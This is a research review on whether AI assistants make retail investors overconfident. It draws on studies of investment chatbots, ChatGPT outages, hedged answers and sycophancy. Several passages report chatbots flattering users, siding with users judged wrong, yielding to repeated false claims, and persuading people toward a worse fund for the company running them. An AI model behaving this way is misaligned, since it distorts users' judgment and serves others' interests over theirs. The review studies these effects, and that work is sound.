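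Suppose Dora starts using the assistant in March and Eli starts in September. Between the winter and the summer, index funds rise from 33% to 43% of Dora's purchases and from 33% to 35% of Eli's. Eli has no assistant yet, so the method treats his 2-point rise as the effect of the market and the season on everyone. Subtracting it from Dora's 10-point rise leaves 8 points as the effect of the assistant. Once Eli starts in September, the method compares him with someone who has not yet started. It averages many such comparisons.

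By this method, adopting the assistant raised the share of new purchases that went into index funds by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta reports this as an increase of about 23%, which implies that the share before adoption was about 33%. The change appeared in the month of adoption, lasted at least nine months, and affected people's holdings as well as their purchases.

Baldinger also calculated each investor's return loss, which is the expected return she gives up, at a given level of risk, by holding too few different investments. Suppose an investor's shares should earn 6% a year, while an equally volatile diversified portfolio should earn 8%. Her return loss is 2 percentage points. Adopting the assistant cut the average return loss by 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios. On $500,000, the average improvement is worth $2,150 a year. This is an expected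 gain calculated from what people held, whereas Barber and Odean measured what their investors actually earned.

### The change of instructions

The comparison between Dora and Eli assumes that, without the assistant, their purchases would have changed in the same way. Adopters had not been shifting towards funds before they used the assistant, which supports this assumption. But Dora may have opened the assistant in March because that was when she decided to sort out her finances. In that case, her purchases would have changed that month even if the assistant had no influence on her.

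Mezzi accidentally created a second test by changing its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions the company sends along with every question. In December 2025, it rewrote the prompt to encourage recommendations of specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. According to Gupta, the share of answers that explicitly recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8.

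Customers did not choose when the instructions changed, so this is better evidence that the advice influenced their trades. But purchases changed by the same amount when the share of answers with recommendations rose by 15 percentage points and when it later fell by 27. The change also came at the turn of the year, when many investors rearrange their holdings for tax reasons. A similar swing in purchases among customers who did not use the assistant would weaken the result.

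Customers had access to the assistant throughout the test, and their behaviour changed when its advice did. They seem to have been deferring to the assistant, since a general rise in their confidence as investors would not easily explain the change.

Baldinger raises the possibility that AI makes people more confident in picking stocks and leads them to trade stocks more. The shift towards funds is evidence against a strong effect of this kind, but she did not measure confidence. Customers who buy the recommended fund may think the assistant is clever, or may think they have become shrewd fund investors themselves.

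### A larger share of funds can hide more trading

Baldinger's main results concern the mix of what people bought, while Barber and Odean's prediction concerns how much they trade. Investors can shift their mix toward funds and still trade more. Suppose an investor buys $1,000 of individual shares and $500 of index funds each month, so funds make up 33% of her purchases. With the assistant, she buys $1,180 of shares and $820 of funds. Funds now make up 41% of her purchases, about the increase that Baldinger found, but she also spends 18% more on individual shares than before.

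Turnover would distinguish this investor from one who had only replaced shares with funds. Baldinger's transaction records could show both turnover and whether the assistant had recommended the extra trades.

Mezzi's customers are also unusual. Prior (2026) reports in *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* that the typical customer is between 40 and 70 and worth over $1 million, and that the company calls itself a fiduciary adviser, meaning one legally bound to act in the client's interest. The assistant could see customers' portfolios. Gupta says people were more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a good investment gives it much less information.

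### Chatbots as stock pickers

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently done well, and they chose mainly by how much media attention a company received. The recommended companies were the subject of nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026).

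*AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the research, reports that the recommended stocks beat the S&P 500 index by 1.75 percentage points over six months. But large companies with rising share prices may all have done well in that period. When Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, recent performance and price relative to book value, the advantage fell to 0.64 percentage points, and this remaining advantage could be due to chance.

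According to the summary, daily turnover in the portfolios that the models managed actively ranged from 3.13% for ChatGPT 5.0 to 9.05% for Claude. Over about 252 trading days, that amounts to replacing the whole portfolio roughly 8 to 23 times a year. The average household in Barber and Odean's records replaced its portfolio 0.75 times a year, and the most active fifth did so about 2.5 times. Even if a round trip now costs only 0.2% of the money moved, an investor who copied the models' portfolios would lose between 1.6 and 4.6 percentage points a year to trading costs.

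An investor who thinks she knows nothing about shares could still do whatever a chatbot recommends each morning. Her frequent trading would make her account look like that of an extremely overconfident trader. Turnover is therefore an even worse measure of self-confidence than it was in the 1990s, when investors at least made their own decisions to trade.

Carlin and colleagues' results need not conflict with Baldinger's, because Carlin's team asked for stocks, while most questions from Mezzi's customers were broader. *AI Financial Advice*, a 2026 working paper, supports this explanation. Its researchers had a representative sample of people write requests for advice on spending and investing, sent the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lifetime effects of following the answers. The advice would have moved people towards diversified share funds, less risk as they aged, and larger savings.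 So the same kind of tool can discourage stock picking when someone asks how to save for retirement, but help with it when they ask which shares to buy.

The company that runs an AI assistant can use it to influence people's investment choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice did not reduce its influence. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less effect than the chatbots.

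### Trading when ChatGPT is unavailable

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how much investors trade. It covers 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that fell within US trading hours. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compares trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Investors could not have planned for the outages, so the comparison avoids the problem that people choose when to adopt a tool.

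During the outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Surveys cited by He suggest that over 40% of private investors use generative AI for investment decisions. If these investors make 40% of the trades and nobody else was affected, their number of trades fell by about 16% (6.3 ÷ 0.4). This effect is substantial but smaller than the one-third increase among the investors who moved from telephone to online trading.

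An investor who can't reach ChatGPT at 11 o'clock may wait and trade at two. We can't tell from an outage of an hour or so whether people cancelled trades or postponed them, so estimates based on outages may overstate how much trading ChatGPT adds over a year. They could also understate the effect if people switched to another chatbot. The data didn't include individual accounts or prompts, so we don't know who stopped trading or what they had meant to ask.

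Investors also seemed to trade more alike when ChatGPT was available. A single common movement explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute share price changes, compared with 11.4% during outages. During outages, measures of disagreement among investors rose and prices were 9% less volatile. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall briefly after heavy selling by private investors, then recover over the following days. He concludes that ChatGPT leads investors to overreact together.

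Overconfidence is one possible reason for the overreaction, and He cites Barber and Odean's work on the illusions of knowledge and control. But investors who get similar answers will trade alike whether or not they are overconfident. On Mezzi, 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for one Vanguard fund that tracks the whole US stock market. Crowding into such a fund does an individual investor little harm, but if many investors sell one company's shares on the same afternoon, each may get a bad price.

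Other evidence suggests that chatbots make private investors better informed. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research in which private investors' trades came to resemble those of large institutions after ChatGPT's release, particularly around quarterly earnings calls. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1.7 million questions about stocks that people put to one of China's largest AI services in the first half of 2024. Use of the service was associated with more informed trading but also, as in He's study, with lower liquidity, which makes shares harder to trade without moving the price.

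People asked mostly about companies that already had their attention, such as large companies, companies whose shares had recently moved and companies in the news. If the models also favour companies in the news, as Carlin and colleagues found, an investor may gain an illusion of knowledge by treating the chatbot's answer as independent support for an idea when both came from the same headlines.

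Ecker and colleagues have one result that supports the view that users learn what the tool does for them. People were more likely to give positive feedback and keep using the service when its answers contained more accurate trading signals. They may have noticed which answers were good, or they may have liked any answer that came before a profit, as Barber and Odean's investors seem to have liked their own decisions after a good year.

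How investors use AI also seems to depend on the online community they post in. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, by Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, compares two websites where investors share ideas. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment analysis, AI use was associated with posts that were more analytical and with more informative trading by private investors. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and preceded higher trading volume and volatility. But people there took up AI after surges in buying, so the excitement may have come before the AI use.

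### Savers who preferred their own portfolios

Unlike these market studies, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked participants what they thought of their own judgment. The experiment involved 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw a portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their own.

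The researchers used two recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative, and assigned them at random. They placed every final portfolio on a scale where 0 is the conservative recommendation and 1 is the aggressive one, and calculated

pass-through = average position after aggressive advice − average position after conservative advice

Pass-through was 0.37, where 0 would mean that everyone ignored the advice, leaving the two averages about equal, and 1 would mean that everyone copied it. About 81% of people revised their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the advice and typically about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

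Some participants wrongly believed their first portfolio was better than the recommended one. They changed their portfolios as much as everyone else did, but less of the change followed the AI's advice. Suppose the AI recommends moving 20% of a pension from bonds into shares. One saver moves 10% from bonds into shares. Another moves 5% from bonds into shares and 5% from one bond fund to another. Both change 10% of their pension, but only half of the second saver's change follows the advice.

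This agrees with the earlier evidence that overconfident people discount advice. But seeing a recommendation still prompted the overconfident savers to make changes, and more of those changes were their own idea. If investors behave like this with real money, an assistant could lead people who don't believe its advice to trade more.

The evidence for that is thin, however. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so we don't know how much the overconfident savers would have revised without it. Choi and colleagues asked for people's opinions after the revisions, so a saver who had ignored the advice may have justified herself by saying her own portfolio was better. Ignoring the advice may also have done her little harm, because the choice of recommendation changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their expected return for that risk.

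### What investors believe about AI advice

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, 47% trusted television and radio, and 29% trusted social media influencers. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI to help them invest.

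Many investors were wrong about how they would be protected if the advice turned out badly. About 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation through official schemes. Financial information from general-purpose chatbots is not regulated, though a tool built to give financial advice probably would be.

An investor who expects to be compensated for losses has less reason to check the assistant's answers, even if she knows exactly how often it is wrong and how little she understands about shares. Her mistake is about who will bear the loss, which makes it different from Ana's and Ben's, but it could still lead her to over-rely on the assistant.

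About 73% of survey respondents said AI can give inaccurate information, while 38% said it was fine to base an investment decision on its output alone. Because these shares add up to 111%, at least 11% of respondents held both opinions. Knowing that AI makes mistakes therefore does not always make people think they need a second source, but the survey doesn't show how many of them have invested on AI output alone.

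*The Double-Edged Mind* describes an experiment that measured confidence directly. The 374 participants had a chatbot, a search engine or no extra information, and made investment decisions with money at stake. Those with the chatbot were more likely than either other group to enter the stock market and to stay in it. They also seemed to find the decisions easier and to be more confident in their choices.

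This experiment is the best support here for the idea that an assistant makes investors bolder, particularly because a search engine did not have the same effect. But people may be confident in a choice because they trust the chatbot that helped them make it. Participants could also use the chatbot to confirm beliefs the researchers had planted, and a sycophantic assistant, which tends to agree with its user, would presumably make that easier. Entering the stock market is also often a good decision for someone with long-term savings, so greater confidence may have corrected excessive caution.

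### More trading and worse results

If AI assistants affect investors the way online trading is thought to have, investors who use them should make more decisions and get worse results. There is some evidence that they make more decisions. People traded less when ChatGPT was down, and they were more willing to enter the market when they had a chatbot. Choi and colleagues also cite Bianchi and Brière (2026), who found that automated advice in employee savings plans increased trading. None of this evidence shows that investors made the additional decisions because they overestimated their own ability, and many of those decisions may have been worth making.

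The second prediction fits poorly with the evidence from Mezzi, where the assistant's users became better diversified. It may hold up better among people who ask chatbots for individual stocks, since Carlin and colleagues found no reliable gain from those picks to offset the cost of the extra trading. The evidence of overreaction reported by He also suggests that some investors sell at poor prices.

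Cheaper trading has made the second prediction harder to satisfy than it was in the 1990s. An investor who gains 0.43 points a year from diversification loses the whole gain if she trades enough to cost her that much:

extra turnover that cancels the gain = 0.43 ÷ cost of a round trip

At the trading cost of roughly 2.9% implied by Barber and Odean's records, trading an extra 15% of the portfolio a year would cancel the gain from the assistant's advice. At 0.2%, it would take an extra 215%. An investor today could therefore trade far too much because she overrates herself and still come out ahead thanks to the advice.

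To separate these effects, a broker could offer an assistant to customers who want one and make a random half of them wait a year. Researchers would record turnover and returns after costs, and note whether the assistant had recommended each trade. Overconfidence should show up mainly in the trades it hadn't recommended. Customers with the assistant should make more of these trades, and the shares they buy in these trades should do worse than the ones they sell, as happened with the investors who went online.

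At the start and end of the year, customers would also estimate how well they could invest with and without the assistant. The broker could then take the assistant away from some of them. Those who had only trusted the assistant should become more cautious, while those who had come to overrate their own ability should keep trading as before.

Such a trial would have to be large. If yearly returns vary between investors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a fall of 1 point is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 16 ÷ 0.05², or 6,400 people in each group. A large broker has enough customers and already holds their trading records, so it would only have to add the questions about confidence.

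## How the assistant's manner changes users' confidence

Online brokers in the 1990s gave investors a lot of data. A chatbot also talks to its users, and it can give the same answer in one sentence or four paragraphs, with a warning that it may be wrong or with praise for the question. If the wording affects users' confidence, access to the assistant alone doesn't explain their overconfidence, and developers could reduce that overconfidence without taking the tool away. Researchers can test this by giving everyone an assistant and varying only how it words its answers.

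### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. A language model calculates a probability for each word or symbol it might produce next. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability it gave to the letter it chose as its confidence. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

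In the experiments, 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 academic or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models got right only 50% to 63% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in the models' answers with the models' own confidence and measured two gaps. The calibration gap is how much further the readers' confidence is from the models' true accuracy. The discrimination gap is how much worse the readers' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by the area under the curve.

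Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to ten answers, nine of which are right, and 30% confidence to the other ten, three of which are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, and its area under the curve is 0.81. If all 20 explanations sound equally assured, a reader might give every answer an 80% chance of being right. Only 12 of the 20 are right, so she is 20 points too confident, and her area under the curve is 0.5. The calibration gap is therefore 20 points and the discrimination gap is 0.31. If she had seen the model's probabilities, she would have known which ten answers to check.

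In the real experiments, the area under the curve was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models and about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. People's confidence was also less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Other replies had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation.

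The phrases about certainty helped when they matched the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this by keeping only the ratings people gave when the two happened to match, and both gaps narrowed. But people did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone who could look up the doubtful answers would probably have gained more.

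The participants were rating the model's answers, so their overconfidence was like Ben's. They also estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each academic subject, and the median estimates ranged from 30% to 45%. Untrained online workers in an earlier study had scored about 35% on such questions. Reading 40 fluent explanations does not seem to have greatly inflated people's view of their own knowledge, though the experiment had no comparison group that read none. Koch suggests that a detailed explanation can also make people feel that they themselves understand more, but this experiment did not test that.

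### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect reliance on AI. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up whatever they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half had an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges regardless of whether the answers were right.

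When the AI didn't hedge, people agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. When it hedged in the first person, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, as expected when the AI's answers are no more accurate than guessing.

An exploratory analysis shows what the hedges cost. Because the questions had only two possible answers, the share of the AI's answers that people accepted follows directly from their accuracy:

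| | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording, AI wrong | 56.4% | 48.0% | 8.4 points |
| First-person wording, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 3.0 points |
| Impersonal wording, AI wrong | 67.2% | 52.0% | 15.2 points |
| Impersonal wording, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | 11.7 points |

When answers were wrong, the impersonal hedge had a larger effect within its group than the first-person hedge had within its own. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were also warier of answers without hedges. They accepted 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67.0% among people who never saw a hedge.

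Whether hedging at random helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it is wrong on a share p of questions, adding a first-person hedge changes the user's accuracy by

p × 8.4 − (1 − p) × 3.0 points

This is positive only if p is above about 26%, or about 43% for the impersonal wording. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points, because people would reject more right answers than wrong ones. These thresholds are rough, since each figure in the table is based on about two answers per person, but they show why a more accurate assistant needs to hedge more selectively.

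In the experiment, access to the AI and hedged wording both had small effects on people's confidence in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 4.30 among people who had the AI and saw no hedges, and 4.22 among people without the AI. Within the groups that saw hedges, a hedge lowered confidence by 0.16 to 0.18. Perhaps more worrying, people with the AI were about as confident as people without it, although they were right 10 percentage points less often. Most people without the AI searched the internet, so they were not relying on memory alone.

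Some ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Showing uncertainty about individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more. Showing uncertainty about the answer as a whole made them less confident in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer also lowered their confidence, but they then clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

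A model needs some sign of which answers are wrong to hedge selectively. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested had one, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes disagreement about how well models can judge their own answers. It also cites evidence that models sometimes invent things with high confidence, and hedges based on the model's confidence would miss those errors.

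### An assistant's confidence can rub off on its user

Most of these experiments measured confidence in particular answers. Koch describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) that bears more directly on the illusion of competence. People's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in themselves after it was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

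Colombatto and colleagues found no such carry-over when people planned an event alone after two rounds of AI advice. Their experiment varied whether people got advice, while Li and colleagues studied how confident the AI sounded. Both results could be right if an AI's confident manner inflates people's self-confidence but access to advice alone does not. But the tasks also differed, so testing this explanation would require having the same people do the same task with confident advice, hesitant advice or none.

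### Flattery and certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on the effects of sycophantic, or flattering, chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to affirm people's views on gun control and another to question them. A third discussed gun control without special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs.

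*What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to an affirming chatbot made people about 4 percentage points more certain of their views and 2.7 points more extreme in them. A questioning chatbot made people's views 2.3 points less extreme than those of people who had talked about pets. These shifts are modest, but they came from one short conversation. A chatbot without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme.

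In an experiment with 557 people, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that a language model's default behaviour inflated confidence about as much as explicit flattery did (*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*). This conflicts with the previous result, which suggests that an ordinary chatbot may be harmless in this respect. They also point out that a chatbot will often agree with a user who suspects that films are changing in length, whether the user thinks they are getting longer or shorter.

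Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated the effects of flattery from those of facts. Affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when both kinds supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided selection of facts accounted for most of the change in opinions.

A user can be misled in this way even if every fact is true. Suppose she is 60% sure that a policy works, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. There are ten relevant facts, five that would each double the odds and five that would each halve them, so all ten together should leave her at 60%. If a chatbot gives her three of the favourable ones and she takes them for a fair sample, her odds become

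1.5 × 2³ = 12 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%

She has weighed each fact correctly but overlooked how the chatbot chose them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate model to argue that sycophancy can make even an ideal reasoner dangerously confident in a false belief. They ran simulations and did not test people.

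*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how chatbots affect people's belief that they were right in a personal conflict. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale of how "in the right" they were, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves roughly 5.2, compared with 4.2 for the others. They were also less willing to apologize or try to repair the relationship. The difference in ratings of being right was larger, at 1.5 to 2 points, when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

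The study had no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, and in these conflicts that doubt may have been healthy or excessive.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. The tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt, and neither did telling them that a reply came from a human or from an AI. Making a chatbot sound colder without changing its verdicts would probably not stop it from making users too confident that they are right.

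### Rating oneself above others

Confidence in one's opinion on gun control, or in having been right in a quarrel, is different from confidence in one's abilities. Rathje and colleagues also asked people to compare themselves with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, and sycophantic chatbots raised these self-ratings.

This is evidence that an assistant's manner can increase overplacement. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent, and a short chat about politics is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent. The cause also seems to be different from borrowed knowledge. The participants had not produced any work with the chatbot's help that they could mistake for their own, so they seem to have thought more highly of themselves because the chatbot agreed with them.

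But people who rate their intelligence more highly don't necessarily rate their ability at a particular task more highly. None of these experiments asked participants to predict how they would score on a test without help and then take it. Getting both help and praise from a chatbot may make people more likely to overrate what they can do alone than getting just one, but none of the experiments combined the two.

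### Why people return to a flattering chatbot

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. They often described it as objective or fair. Rathje and colleagues' participants likewise saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, and they saw disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users who think they have received an impartial second opinion have little reason to seek another.

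*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. When people could choose among response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. People's willingness to return to an assistant is therefore a poor measure of their trust in its accuracy or their confidence in themselves.

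### What developers recommend and how models behave

Microsoft advises designers to use hedges like those Kim and colleagues tested. Its design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example and says such wording can reduce overreliance. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users. This warning fits the results of Kim's experiment. Four of the five researchers on that experiment worked at Microsoft.

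Outside researchers have measured how often models flatter or give in to their users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

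Estimates of how often models give in to users on factual questions vary widely. Iyer describes SycEval, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, which found sycophancy in 58% of exchanges about mathematics and medicine, but that figure includes cases where the user was right and the model correctly changed its answer. When users were wrong, models gave in most often if the objection came with a citation, much as doctors were more willing to accept a model's wrong answer if it included a citation. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reported on a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, depending on the model.

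A model could do well on the last test and badly on Cheng and colleagues' test, because it is easier to stick to an answer about a square than to tell someone she treated her sister badly. None of these measurements tests whether a model praises weak work and whether its users then overrate their ability, which would be more relevant to the illusion of competence.

### Could training on approval reward flattery?

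Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer long, confident or flattering answers, the chatbot will learn to give them, even if nobody intended it.

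Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose that people choose the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical account, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the flattering answer by

1.5^(1/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the flattering one 98% of the time. Real training is messier and may stop well short of this, but the calculation shows how a 60% preference can become a near-universal habit.

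Good evidence supports the first step, that people prefer such answers. It includes the experiments on sycophancy and research, cited by Steyvers and colleagues, showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people more accurate, but those who saw them were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none). A developer who judged the two versions by users' enthusiasm would have picked the one that left users less accurate.

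Evidence for the second step, that training on these preferences made chatbots sycophantic, is weaker. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, but they did not train any models to test it. Steyvers and colleagues offer preference training as one hypothesis for why explanations sound too sure. Their other hypothesis is that once a model has produced an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports it, which does not involve approval. Cheng and colleagues also cite a BBC report that OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic. The episode shows that a developer can change how much a chatbot flatters its users, but it does not show which part of the training was responsible.

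It is less clear that approval specifically rewards answers that make users feel competent. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants wanted to feel understood, and in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, validation made conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people certain. Training on approval might therefore produce a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to but doesn't make users surer of themselves, unless it also learns to omit facts they would rather not hear.

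## Which interface designs restore accurate self-assessment

If an assistant's wording can make users too confident, other features of its interface might correct that overconfidence. Designers have tried delays, prompts to think again, reports on how a person has been using the assistant, and questions for users to answer without it. Most of these designs were meant to fix other problems, so researchers may have called one a success without measuring whether it made users' self-assessments more accurate.

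Some studies measured whether people accepted wrong advice, some how much of the work they handed over, and some how accurately they judged themselves. A design can improve one of these without changing the others. Suppose Ana overrates her unaided score by 2 points, and a new interface helps her correct three wrong AI answers that she used to accept. Her overreliance falls from 5 of 6 wrong answers accepted to 2 of 6, and her joint score with the AI rises from 13 to 16. But she has learned nothing about how well she would do alone, and she may take the better result as proof of her own ability.

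### Making people think before they accept advice

The best-known designs for reducing reliance on wrong advice use cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

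Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the interface displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked its wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. People with a forcing design picked the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

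Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply how people did when it was right:

without forcing: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 72 = 56

with forcing: 0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 67 ≈ 57

People with forcing designs seem to have lost about 5 points on questions where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled their gain on questions where it was wrong. They were more suspicious of the AI, but only somewhat better at telling when its advice was wrong.

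Forcing designs also take time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 questions adds up to 50 minutes. If the AI is wrong on 25 of them and the wait lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, it prevents four mistakes, or one for every 12.5 minutes of waiting. If the AI is wrong on only 5, the same wait prevents 0.8 mistakes, or one for every 62.5 minutes. An accurate assistant therefore needs to interrupt people selectively, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving forcing designs for decisions where they are likely to help.

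Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they did best on the AI's wrong answers with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Yet the people who enjoy hard thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs less. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would probably drop forcing, as it would first-person hedges.

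### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help people catch an AI's mistakes if it makes the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats reliance as a trade-off between the effort of checking and the harm from missed errors. A sensible user skips a check that takes more time than it saves, but an explanation can make the check quick enough to be worthwhile. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and each missed error wastes half an hour, skipping the check loses an average of 1.5 minutes per answer, so a one-minute check is worthwhile but a three-minute check isn't.

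In one experiment, 340 participants solved mazes with four exits, helped by an AI that named the correct exit 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, which were tedious to solve by hand, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, they also got more of the large mazes right.

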